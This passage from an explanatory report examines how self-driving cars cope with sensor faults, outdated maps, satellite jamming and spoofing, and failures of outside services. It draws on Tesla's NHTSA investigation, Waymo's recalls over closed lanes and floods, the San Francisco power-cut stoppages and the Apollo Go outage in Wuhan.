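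Misalignment had a similar effect. BEVFusion's NDS was 0.703 with both sensors, 0.536 with lidar alone, and 0.424 with the cameras and lidar badly misaligned. The lidar-only test used a correctly aligned lidar, so the comparison slightly favours lidar alone if the lidar was the misaligned sensor. The tests are cruder than the misalignment a car is likely to experience. In Liu and colleagues' version, even the mildest setting rotates a sensor by one degree, but only in some frames. A garage that refits a windscreen camera badly might leave it half a degree out in every frame.

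### Training with sensors removed

BEVFusion failed without lidar partly because it had always received data from both sensors in training. The usual remedy is *modality dropout*, which hides a sensor in some training examples so that the model learns to work with the others. MambaFusion uses this method. Essl and colleagues used a more systematic version for SB-BEVFusion, in which every training example appeared three times: with both sensors, with lidar only and with cameras only. They also used a simple average in place of the original step for combining features, and the software skips this average if a sensor is missing.

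This raised mAP with lidar alone from 0.564 to 0.645, and with cameras alone from 0.011 to 0.200. With both sensors working, NDS fell only from 0.703 to 0.697, and mAP rose slightly. Each pass through the training data also used three times as many examples. UniBEV, which is designed for different combinations of sensors, does much better than BEVFusion with cameras alone, but its mAP with both sensors is 0.027 lower. Some of that gap may come from other differences between the models.

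Removing sensors in training helped far less when the data was corrupted. Across the 15 corrupted conditions that Essl and colleagues tested, BEVFusion's average NDS was 0.527 and SB-BEVFusion's was 0.532. This is probably because the software skips a sensor only if the sensor has been identified as missing. When a sensor sends bad data, the model still averages it with the good data. Developers therefore also need to train with corrupted data, or give the car a way to detect a faulty sensor and switch it off.

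Hiding sensors at random can also leave a model relying mainly on one sensor when both work. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) addresses this with a training penalty. The penalty applies only to examples without faults, so the model can still rely less on a sensor when its data is bad.

### From detection scores to driving

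Detection scores penalize a missed car in a side street about as much as a missed car straight ahead, and they do not show what the vehicle would do next. In a *closed-loop* test, the model's steering and braking change what the sensors detect in the following frames, so a small early error can grow into a crash or correct itself.

The same work on variance-guided fusion runs closed-loop tests on an *end-to-end* model, which goes from sensor data to a driving plan without a separate detector. The CARLA simulator replays each route with the camera corrupted, with the lidar corrupted and with both corrupted. For every route, the software randomly selects one type of camera fault and one type of lidar fault, and some tests use stronger faults than any in training. The baseline model has the same design but lacks the mechanism that shifts weight between sensors, so the comparison isolates the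 effect of that mechanism better than one between unrelated models would.

Each fault lasts for the whole route, so the test measures how well a car drives with a permanently bad sensor. It does not cover the first second after a healthy sensor fails, when the car may already be committed to a turn. CARLA's usual driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and other violations. A car that stops safely after losing its camera can therefore score lower than one that drives on and happens not to hit anything.

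*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) runs such tests outside simulation, altering camera and lidar data and recording whether the vehicle completes its course and how far it strays from the intended path. With one type of camera alteration, the vehicle completed the course once and failed four times, even though its average deviation from the path was small. A team that looked only at average deviation would miss those failures.

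### The dispute over camera-only cars

Tesla has concluded that its cars are better off without radar or lidar. It began removing radar in 2021 and ultrasonic sensors in 2022. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an AI-generated article on a Chinese finance site, summarises Elon Musk's argument that conflicting data from several sensors confuses the system, and that this ambiguity is a greater risk than relying on one type of sensor. Tesla also developed a high-precision radar and fitted it to some Model S and Model X cars, but later abandoned it, judging that it added more noise than useful signal.

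The faulty radar in the worked example and UniBEV's lower score with a damaged lidar support part of this argument. An extra sensor can make the estimate worse, particularly if the software gives it too much weight. But removing the radar only ends the disagreement between sensors and doesn't correct the cameras' errors. If glare hides a stopped car from the cameras, a camera-only system has no other sensor that could detect it.

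Developers who use several sensors reply that the extra ones matter most in rare conditions. In the same article, experts from lidar makers, who have a commercial interest in the answer, argue that unusual road conditions, though rare across the industry, are a certainty for the driver who meets them. Cost used to be a strong argument for Tesla's side, but lidar prices in China have fallen to around 1,000 yuan (roughly $140), and cars that cost around 100,000 yuan now have one.

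Musk may partly agree with the case for combining radar with cameras. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出"雷达拯救我们"文件* (2026), which retells a story from the news site Electrek, reports that Musk overruled Tesla engineers who warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras. According to the article, he later wrote in a private message that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but that no satisfactory radar was available. If this second-hand account is right, part of the dispute is about how good radar was in 2021.

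The choice also depends on how harmful it is to brake for objects that are not there. In 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas. It closed the case on 2 July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard to drivers, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). This suggests that unnecessary braking did limited harm in those cars, but it does not show how often a radar would have caused or prevented it.

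A fair test would run both designs on the same roads in the same fog and count both missed vehicles and false braking. Differences between Tesla and robotaxi fleets are hard to interpret because the fleets also differ in software, routes and who is responsible for driving.

### The US investigation into Tesla

NHTSA is still investigating how Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), behaves in poor visibility. FSD relies entirely on cameras, and the driver has to supervise it. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after reports of four crashes. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. According to 快科技, this is the last stage before the agency closes a case or seeks a recall.

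The alleged defect is in the software that should detect when the cameras' view is impaired and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that the agency identified nine crashes in the first stage of its investigation. One person died in these crashes and another was injured. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

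Tesla began developing an update to the warning software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from November 2023. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents. Tesla told the agency that gaps in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all such crashes consistently, so the true number of crashes may be higher.

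These findings show that drivers were a weaker backup than they appeared, because a driver who does not know that the cameras are failing has less reason to take over. They do not establish that radar would have prevented the crashes. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, NHTSA asks why a 2024 update changed the alert for degraded performance from red to yellow and removed its chime. It also asks how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear weather, fog, smoke and glare, and whether changes that reduced false braking also made the system miss more real hazards.

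The question most relevant to the dispute is about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA believes the document bears on Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system, and has asked for the related test records and internal messages. It has also asked for any tests in poor visibility from before and after Tesla dropped radar, which could provide some of the missing comparison. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including the one about the radar document. The investigation was still open in early December 2026.

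## Relying on maps and satellite positioning

A map can provide a car with the shape of the road beyond the lorry in front, which no sensor can detect. But the map describes the road as it was when last surveyed, and it helps only if the car can determine its position on the map.

### What a detailed map stores

The navigation map on a phone represents roads as lines that meet at junctions. A detailed driving map, which engineers often call an HD (high-definition) map, describes individual lanes, typically to within about 10 centimetres. It has several layers, which go out of date in different ways.

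| Layer | Examples | What makes it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry | Lane edges, kerbs, stop lines | Repainting, a new cycle lane |
| Connections and rules | Which lanes join, speed limits, which light applies to which lane | A new turning ban |
| Landmarks | Poles, walls, stored lidar points | Demolition, temporary barriers, snow banks |
| Temporary conditions | Closed lanes and ramps | A crew that starts early or finishes late |

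The car's satellite receiver, wheel sensors and inertial sensors give a rough position, which may be several metres out. To refine it, the software compares the latest lidar scan or camera image with the stored landmarks, tries slightly different positions and headings, and keeps the combination that fits best.

A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.8 metres to spare on each side. A satellite positioning error of 3 metres could put it in the next lane, while a good landmark match is usually accurate to about 10 centimetres.

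This accuracy depends on the landmarks staying where the map shows them. If the software gives ten landmarks equal weight and a road crew has moved one of them 1 metre sideways, the car's estimated position shifts by 10 centimetres. If the crew has moved five of them the same way, the shift is 50 centimetres. The software can discard one landmark that is inconsistent with the other nine, but if five have moved together, it cannot tell which five. An outdated map can therefore cause errors in the car's estimated position as well as in its information about the road.

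### How quickly a map goes out of date

Assume that a road network has one relevant change per 1,000 kilometres per day, and that each map refresh includes every change so far. The number of outdated features grows steadily from zero after one refresh to its maximum just before the next, so the average is half the maximum:

Weekly refresh: 1 × 7 ÷ 2 = 3.5 outdated features per 1,000 km

Daily refresh: 1 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5 outdated features per 1,000 km

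A car that drives 300 kilometres a day would encounter about one outdated map feature a day if its map were refreshed weekly, and about one a week if it were refreshed daily.

Surveying, checking and publishing also take time. A two-day delay adds two outdated features to each average, raising them to 5.5 and 2.5. A team that already refreshes daily would gain little from refreshing twice a day, which would lower its average only from 2.5 to 2.25. Cutting the delay to one day while still refreshing daily would lower it to 1.5.

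A weekly map refresh has only about a 5% chance of capturing a lane closure that lasts eight hours. If it does, the map will show the lane as closed for up to a week after the crew has reopened it. Operators therefore need a live map layer for short closures, with a start and end time for each.

### Finding changes with the fleet

Cars can report places where their sensors disagree with the map. Suppose each passing car detects 60% of outdated features and wrongly flags one in 1,000 correct ones. On 1,000 kilometres of road with 5,000 mapped features, of which 3.5 are outdated, one pass produces about two true reports and five false ones. If the map team waits for two cars to flag the same feature, false reports almost disappear, but two passes confirm only 36% of the real changes.

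More passes would find more changes, so the map of a busy street might be updated in minutes, while that of a country lane might take weeks. The calculation also assumes that the cars make independent errors, but a tree that hides a new sign from one car will probably hide it from the next.

Real map changes are rare, which makes detecting them hard to study. For *Trust, but Verify* (2021), John Lambert and James Hays searched thousands of hours of fleet recordings and assembled a public collection of about 1,000 drives, about 200 of which contained a real map change. They trained their detectors largely on maps they had altered by computer, and found these could also recognise real changes. Artificial changes are probably tidier than real ones, which can leave a half-erased lane line next to its replacement.

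### Detailed maps, light maps and no maps

Developers disagree about how much a car should rely on a map. *Light-map* designs store the road network and some rules, and use live sensor data for lane edges. *Map-free* designs use sensors for almost everything, though most still follow directions from a navigation map.

| Design | What the car loses if the map is wrong | What it loses if the map is missing |
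|---|---|---|
| Detailed map | Correct lanes, the expected position of traffic lights, possibly its own position | Usually the ability to drive on that road at all |
| Light map | The right speed limit or the right lane for a turn | Advance planning; it can still follow the lane |
| Map-free | At most, the right turning | Directions to its destination |

A car that drives without a map is least affected when maps or satellite positioning fail because it relies mainly on its sensors, but this also makes it more vulnerable when the sensors fail. In tests by Liu and colleagues, snow more than halved the scores of models that draw lane boundaries from live data. A detailed map would still contain the lane edges under the snow, but the car could use them only if it could recognise enough landmarks to locate itself.

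A map-free model can also depend on an old map without its developers noticing. Abbaspour and colleagues described models that scored well because they had memorised the places in their training data. If the city moves a lane at a memorised junction, the model may still draw the lane in its old position, and no map team can update the memorised layout.

To compare the designs fairly, testers would drive the same routes with a correct map, a deliberately wrong map and no map. Ordinary driving gives too little evidence because map errors are rare, at 3.5 outdated features per 1,000 kilometres. The wrong-map test matters most for a car that relies on a detailed map, because its software needs a rule for when sensor data should override the map.

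### Satellite positioning, jamming and false signals

Navigation satellites broadcast their positions and the time. A receiver compares the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites to calculate its own position and correct its clock. Radio waves travel about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond (a billionth of a second), so a signal that bounces off a building and arrives 100 nanoseconds late makes the satellite appear 30 metres further away than it is. Correction services can reduce errors to a few centimetres under open sky, but they cannot remove the errors caused by reflections between tall buildings.

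Satellite positioning signals are extremely weak by the time they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out, which is called *jamming*. A jammed receiver usually loses its position altogether, which software can detect. In *spoofing*, somebody broadcasts false signals that the receiver accepts as real. This failure is silent because the receiver keeps reporting a position that looks valid.

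Interference with satellite signals can affect road vehicles that nobody is targeting. In 2024, when Israel's military was disrupting satellite signals to defend against missiles and drones, navigation apps showed drivers in Israel as being in Beirut. At the 2019 Geneva Motor Show, cars from several manufacturers displayed a position in Buckingham, England, and a date in 2036. If a car uses satellite time to timestamp its sensor data, a wrong date could matter as much as a wrong position.

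A slow drift in the reported position is harder to detect than a jump from Geneva to England, which is easy to reject because no car can travel that fast. In a 2020 paper, Junjie Shen and colleagues tested Apollo's positioning method, which combines satellite, lidar and inertial data, using simulated false satellite signals on recorded drives. When the other sources were uncertain, the software gave the false signal more weight, and the error grew quickly. With the most effective settings, the attack shifted the estimated position far enough to steer a car off the road within two minutes in at least 97% of trials.

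Europe's Galileo satellites now sign the data they broadcast, so a suitable receiver can reject a forged message. The signatures do not protect against jamming, and they give limited protection against an attacker who records genuine signals and rebroadcasts them late, because the signature is still valid even though the arrival time is wrong.

### How long a car can manage without satellites

When a car loses its satellite position, it can estimate where it is by *dead reckoning*, which means adding its measured movements to its last known position. Errors in those measurements accumulate. The table shows how they grow for a car travelling at 25 metres a second (90 kilometres an hour), assuming a rotation sensor that is wrong by 0.01 degrees a second, a wheel-speed error of 0.5%, and an accelerometer error of 0.05 metres per second squared.

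| Time without a correction | Sideways error from the rotation sensor | Error along the road, using wheel speed | Error along the road, using only the accelerometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.2 m | 1.3 m | 2.5 m |
| 20 seconds | 0.9 m | 2.5 m | 10 m |
| 60 seconds | 7.9 m | 7.5 m | 90 m |

The wheel-speed error grows in proportion to time, while the other two grow with its square:

Sideways error = ½ × speed × rotation error × time²

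(The rotation error must be in radians a second, so 0.01 degrees becomes 0.000175.)

The sideways error reaches the car's 0.8 metres of spare room after about 19 seconds, or nearly 500 metres of driving. If the car's heading was already off by 0.1 degrees when the signal disappeared, it takes about 12 seconds. Better sensors would extend these times, and a wheel slipping on ice would shorten them.

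Landmarks stop the errors from building up. If the car passes a usable landmark every 200 metres, or every 8 seconds, and each match removes the accumulated error, dead reckoning adds an error of only about 0.14 metres sideways and 1 metre along the road between matches. Lane markings correct the sideways error but do almost nothing to help the car measure its progress along a straight road. For that, it needs a landmark such as a sign or a bridge.

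A car that passes landmarks often enough can drive indefinitely without satellite positioning, provided its map is correct. Long roadworks can remove this backup, because the crew may have moved the barriers and repainted the lanes that the car would otherwise match to its map.

### Waymo cars in closed freeway lanes

Between April and November 2026, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly entered freeway lanes and ramps that road crews had closed. In its recall filing, Waymo gave reasons other than an outdated map, although its robotaxis use detailed maps.

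The first incidents were in Phoenix. One car on 11 April and five on 19 April failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which contains Waymo's account. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced operational measures, including some to improve awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into a closed lane. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

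On 8 June, Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall the 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways without a human driver. Waymo attributed the defect to cars giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. It did not mention a map error, and it left the separate field for the cause blank in both the June filing and the amended July version. An outdated map could still have contributed, but the filing does not establish that it did.

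The remedy addressed both parts of the defect. New software recognized construction zones better, gave them higher priority relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned zones better and to let remote assistance do more if a car entered one. It began updating the cars on 16 June, started to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and finished the updates by 29 June. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reported that the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

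Phil Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, criticized this response in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*. He counted the construction zones as the third problem that Waymo had failed to solve with a quick fix, and noted that the company took no apparent action immediately after the first Phoenix incident. The order of events partly supports him. The April measures included better information about closures, but in May cars drove between cones, which the filing attributes to recognition, priorities or both. However, Waymo twice restricted freeway driving while it worked on the problem.

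The June remedy did not end the incidents either. Cars entered closed lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November, and three more did so on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Those three entered lanes that a crew had marked with cones. Waymo had updated its software three days earlier to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the new recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

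California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that the ban applied to Waymo's deployment and driverless-testing permits. The department cited two Bay Area incidents, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). In one, three cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101, and in the other, a car on Highway 280 tried to pass police who were slowing traffic.

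It is unclear whether the Highway 101 incident came before or after the software update. A DMV spokesperson said it happened on 5 November, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), but the recall notice describes three cars entering coned-off lanes on 9 November. These may be separate incidents, or one of the dates may be wrong.

Waymo then stopped freeway driving in all five areas where it had offered it: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). On 19 November it filed recall 26E086, which covered 4,488 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation systems, apparently the whole fleet. The wording Wilkins quotes from the notice, "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, again concerns what the cars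 recognised and did. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents and was still working on a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

### What better closure data could have prevented

Closure data would probably have helped most in Phoenix. The construction there was planned, so a timely, accurate list of closed ramps could have kept the cars on other routes even though they failed to recognise the signs. It is unclear from the filing whether Waymo lacked this data or had it and did not use it effectively. Five cars made the same mistake on 19 April, so a quick report from the first might also have protected the others if they reached the same closure later.

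The Bay Area incidents in May are less clear. A list that gave only the road and the hours would not have shown which lane was closed. Even with that detail, a car that gave too much priority to avoiding another hazard might still have entered the lane. Routing the cars away from freeways would have avoided the problem but made trips longer.

Closure data can also help a car interpret what it detects. Imagine a detector that recognises 95% of closed lanes and wrongly reports 0.5% of open ones as closed. If one lane in 1,000 is closed, the probability that a reported closure is real is only:

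(0.001 × 0.95) ÷ (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.005) = 16%

Software that relied on this figure might treat the report as a false alarm. If a road authority's notice had already raised the probability of a closure to 50%, the same detection would raise it to 99.5%. But if the detector missed the cones, the probability would fall to about 5%, and the car might enter the lane despite the notice. A safer rule is to stay out of any lane the notice lists until somebody confirms it has reopened. These figures are invented, and Waymo has not described its software as working this way.

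Assuming a lane is open because it is not on the list of closures would be dangerous, since the list may be incomplete. Suppose a fleet encounters 1,000 closures in a month, of which 700 are planned, and the data lists 95% of the planned ones in time. The cars can use the data to avoid 665 closures but must recognise the other 335 themselves. If they miss 1% of those, they will enter about three closed lanes, compared with ten if they had no data. Halving the miss rate without the data would reduce the ten to five. An operator has good reason both to use the data and to improve recognition, especially as the data gives an independent warning when the cameras fail to recognise a sign.

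Correcting a map can also be a temporary fix while engineers work on the driving software. According to NHTSA (2026), Waymo had updated its vehicle maps by 20 April as part of an interim remedy for a separate problem, in which its cars could drive into flooded roads. Map corrections work for places that somebody can identify in advance, but they would not have helped on Highway 280, where the police were creating the obstruction as they drove.

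## Relying on outside services and remote staff

A map cannot show that an underpass flooded ten minutes ago, or that a power cut has just put out the traffic lights. A car or its operator may learn of such events from a weather service, a traffic feed, other vehicles or remote staff. The developer controls few of these sources, and most of them reach the car over a mobile network, which can also fail.

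### What each service does

| Service | Main use | If it stops | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather alerts | The operator closes routes or pauses service | Cars have only their own sensors to detect a flood | Cars head for a flood, or the operator pauses service for nothing |
| Traffic feed | Choosing a route | The car assumes typical speeds for the time of day, and trips take longer | The car joins a jam or heads for a closed road |
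| Cloud services | Assigning trips, sending map and software updates | The car finishes its trip with the data on board and takes no new ones | One bad instruction reaches the whole fleet |
| Messages from other vehicles | Warning of hidden vehicles or sudden braking | The car knows only what its own sensors detect | The car brakes for nothing |
| Remote assistance | Interpreting unclear scenes | The car waits or pulls over | The car acts on bad advice, as in Austin |

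The third column describes a car designed to manage without these services. To do so, the car or its operator first has to notice that a service has stopped. This is hard because an empty list of weather alerts may mean either that no storm is coming or that the connection broke an hour ago. Providers can remove this ambiguity with a *heartbeat*, a short message sent every minute or so even when there is nothing to report. But a heartbeat does not help when the provider is working normally and has not yet issued an alert.

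### Floods that came before the alerts

On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, reached a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles an hour (64 kilometres an hour). According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Claims Journal reported that the water swept the car into a creek.

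The car had detected the floodwater, so better sensors might not have helped. The filing describes the defect as a failure to stop for such water on higher-speed roads. The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis keep driving into floods* attributes this to software that had no rule for stopping at water, but Waymo left the filing's cause field blank.

Waymo restricted its service the same day, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from higher-speed roads when and where the risk of flooding was elevated. On 24 April its Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles, all of which already had these restrictions as an interim remedy. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter dated 11 May, notes that the final remedy was still under development and requires Waymo to describe it in an amended filing.

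The interim remedy made the cars more dependent on weather data. They could still drive into water they had detected, so their safety depended on Waymo knowing about the risk before they reached the water.

On 20 May, a month after the restrictions began, an unoccupied car got stuck in flood water in Atlanta. The National Weather Service had not yet issued a flash flood warning, watch or advisory, and none of Waymo's internal triggers had taken effect, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*. Waymo told the AJC, an Atlanta newspaper, that the weather service's alerts "are just one of the inputs in our weather monitoring", but no other input prompted it to act in time. Blocked storm drains contributed to the flooding, and several rainfall measurements provide little redundancy if none of them can detect a blocked drain.

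Official weather data also has gaps. Waymo (2022) pointed out that weather stations are typically at airports, where conditions can differ from those a few miles away. One station in the hills south of San Francisco Bay is at 3,553 feet, above most of the region's clouds. Waymo therefore built its own weather map. However, a map of current conditions cannot show a flood risk until the rain has started.

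A member of the newspaper's staff was riding in another Waymo in Atlanta that day. Her car got stuck three times, and a trip that normally took 20 minutes took two and a half hours. She said the car entered one flooded road at normal speed, which, if she was right, was worse than the behaviour in the recall filing. The newspaper also asked Waymo how a car would respond to flooding not caused by weather, such as a burst water main, but Waymo did not answer. Because no forecast would help, such a flood would be a good test of whether the car can manage without one.

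The interim remedy described in the recall filing restricted where and when the cars drove but did not change how they responded to water. The Atlanta car got stuck because those restrictions did not take effect in time. The filing therefore supports a narrower conclusion than The Next Web's, which is that Atlanta proved a software patch had failed.

By 21 May, Waymo had halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, and in San Antonio, where service had been paused since late April, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. Pausing works when the warning comes early enough. KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather* reported that Waymo had suspended service there on 25 December 2025 after an early-morning flash flood warning.

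A fleet can also produce its own warnings. Suppose 200 cars each pass the same underpass once every two hours, and the underpass floods 20 minutes before the official alert. About 33 cars will reach the water before the alert. If the first car to detect the water reports it, and the operator reroutes the others within a minute, only about two more will arrive. This works for any cause of flooding, but only if the first car recognises the water.

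Waymo had more notice of the storm that hit San Francisco on 18 November 2026. The company said it had tracked the storm in advance and reduced the number of cars on the road, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Some cars still had problems before Waymo paused service at about 11 a.m. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*, describes a car that stopped in front of water spouting from a manhole and blocked one of the only passable lanes. A passenger elsewhere in the city said his car had pulled over at least ten times in an hour and a half and that he could no longer reach customer support.

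Stopping in front of water is safer for passengers than driving into it, but it can block the road for everyone else. Four days later, Waymo announced that it would pause its Bay Area service from 4 a.m. on 23 November, before the next storms and unusually high tides (ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026)). It is unclear whether Waymo has finished the final remedy for the April defect.

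### What remote staff can do

When a Waymo car requests remote assistance, its software can "use or reject" the advice it receives, according to a company letter quoted by Futurism. Only a US-based Event Response Team can move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

The passenger in Atlanta said that a customer service agent had twice reversed her car out of water. This doesn't quite fit Waymo's description. The agent may have suggested a path that the software then followed, which would feel much the same to a passenger.

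Communication delays are one reason to have remote staff advise the car instead of steering it. Particle News, a news aggregator, reports that Waymo gave a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. At the longer delay, sending an image to the agent and a command back takes half a second, even if the agent reacts instantly. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 7 metres in that time. The delay matters much less if the car is stationary and the agent is only answering a question.

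Waymo has two centres in the United States and two in the Philippines, with about half its agents in each country. Senator Markey's office argues that using overseas staff creates extra safety, security and privacy risks, and he has asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's use of remote staff (Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026)). Having four sites protects the service if one building loses power, but the Philippine centres could not replace the Event Response Team if both US centres went offline. Having four sites also doesn't help much if the whole fleet needs advice at once.

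### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city. The outage also disrupted mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the software sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff that it was safe to proceed. According to Waymo, a sharp rise in these requests created a backlog, and the slow responses added to congestion on already crowded streets.

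During a December power outage in San Francisco, Waymo's robotaxis stopped for at least two minutes nearly 1,600 times, according to Waymo data cited by city officials. People had to move more than 60 of the cars by hand, and some of the stopped cars blocked emergency crews and buses (ABC7 News, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

Waymo's telephone hotline for emergency services was overloaded too. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and one emergency crew waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The SFCTA, the county's transport authority, notes that Waymo also blamed the slow answers on the surge in assistance requests. A single event had knocked out the traffic lights, increased the cars' requests for help and made it harder for fire crews to get a stopped car moved.

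### How a queue stops a fleet

An illustrative calculation shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 1,000 cars each send two requests an hour, and each request takes one minute to answer. The average number of staff answering requests at any moment is:

1,000 × 2 × 1 ÷ 60 = 33

A team of 40 can handle the requests. If these arrive at random and vary in length, about one in five has to wait, for an average of nine seconds.

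Suppose the traffic lights go out and each of 1,000 cars sends ten requests an hour. The 40 staff can answer 2,400 of those 10,000 requests, leaving 7,600 unanswered each hour.

In practice, a car waiting for an answer sends no new requests, so the backlog grows only until requests from the moving cars fall to the rate staff can handle. At ten requests an hour each, five times the earlier rate, 240 moving cars produce 2,400 requests an hour, which is as many as the staff can answer. The other 760 cars, about three-quarters of the fleet, are standing still, with 40 being helped and 720 waiting. Staff answer 40 requests a minute, so each car waits about 18 minutes.

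The operator would need about 167 staff to keep up, most of whom would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. Preventing the requests would be cheaper. If telling every car in the area about the power cut prevented four requests in five, demand would fall back to 2,000 an hour and the original 40 staff could cope.

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles (Waymo, 2026), or one for every 43 cars, compared with one for every 25 in this example. However, Particle News reports that the cars resolve most requests themselves before anyone responds, so the agents may have less work than if they answered every request.

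### Explanations and changes

Before Waymo published its account, Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, an analysis on the website of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, suggested several explanations, which he labelled speculation. The cars might have lost their connection to remote staff, or stayed connected but rejected all the advice they received. Or Waymo might have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests, which can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. Waymo's account confirms a backlog but does not mention lost connections or explain how the company decided which requests to handle first.

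Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. If staff answer requests in the order they arrive, they may tell a car to proceed while the car in front is still waiting. To clear the jam, they may have to answer the front car's request first, which is difficult if the system treats every car separately.

He also argues that a car may belong at Level 3 instead of Level 4 if it waits for advice by pausing in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not. On this view, remote staff are part of how the car reaches safety, so a developer cannot treat them as a convenience.

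Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stoppages looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. The two are hard to separate here, because the requests came from confirmation rules that Waymo had designed into its system when the service was smaller, and the company's main change was to the information the software receives.

Waymo said it was giving its cars more information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It also promised to improve its emergency procedures and update its training for emergency services. The extra information should reduce requests as the calculation describes, but it is also a new outside source that can be wrong. If glare hides a working red light from the camera and the car has been told there is a power cut, it may treat the light as a four-way stop, and there may no longer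 be a person checking. Police were also directing traffic at some junctions that day, so treating every dark signal as a four-way stop would sometimes have been wrong. One of Waymo's November 2026 recalls concerned cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers).

### When the network or the cloud fails

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan, China. The stoppage affected at least 100 cars, according to a traffic police officer quoted by Reuters (2026). Police blamed a "system failure" and were still investigating the cause the next day. Customer service staff told local media that the problem was linked to "network abnormalities", according to EVMagz, but Baidu had not yet made an official statement.

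The cars' emergency buttons also failed and the customer hotlines were busy, so some passengers called the police. TechNode (2026) reports several rear-end collisions with the stopped cars. Police and company staff evacuated passengers one vehicle at a time, finishing in the early hours of the next day.

If the network was at fault, the cars and their emergency buttons may have relied on the same connection. A button with its own modem and a different mobile operator would be more likely to keep working, unless the two operators share a mast or a power supply.

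Developers also have to decide how long a car may drive without a connection. If every car stops the moment it loses contact, a 30-second network fault could block streets all over a city. If a car may continue for two minutes, it can travel about 1.7 kilometres at 50 kilometres an hour, which is enough to leave most tunnels or find a place to park. During those two minutes, it cannot receive notice of a new road closure or an instruction to stop. The car must therefore carry everything it needs to end the trip, including the map of the surrounding streets.

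### How a radio station disabled car screens

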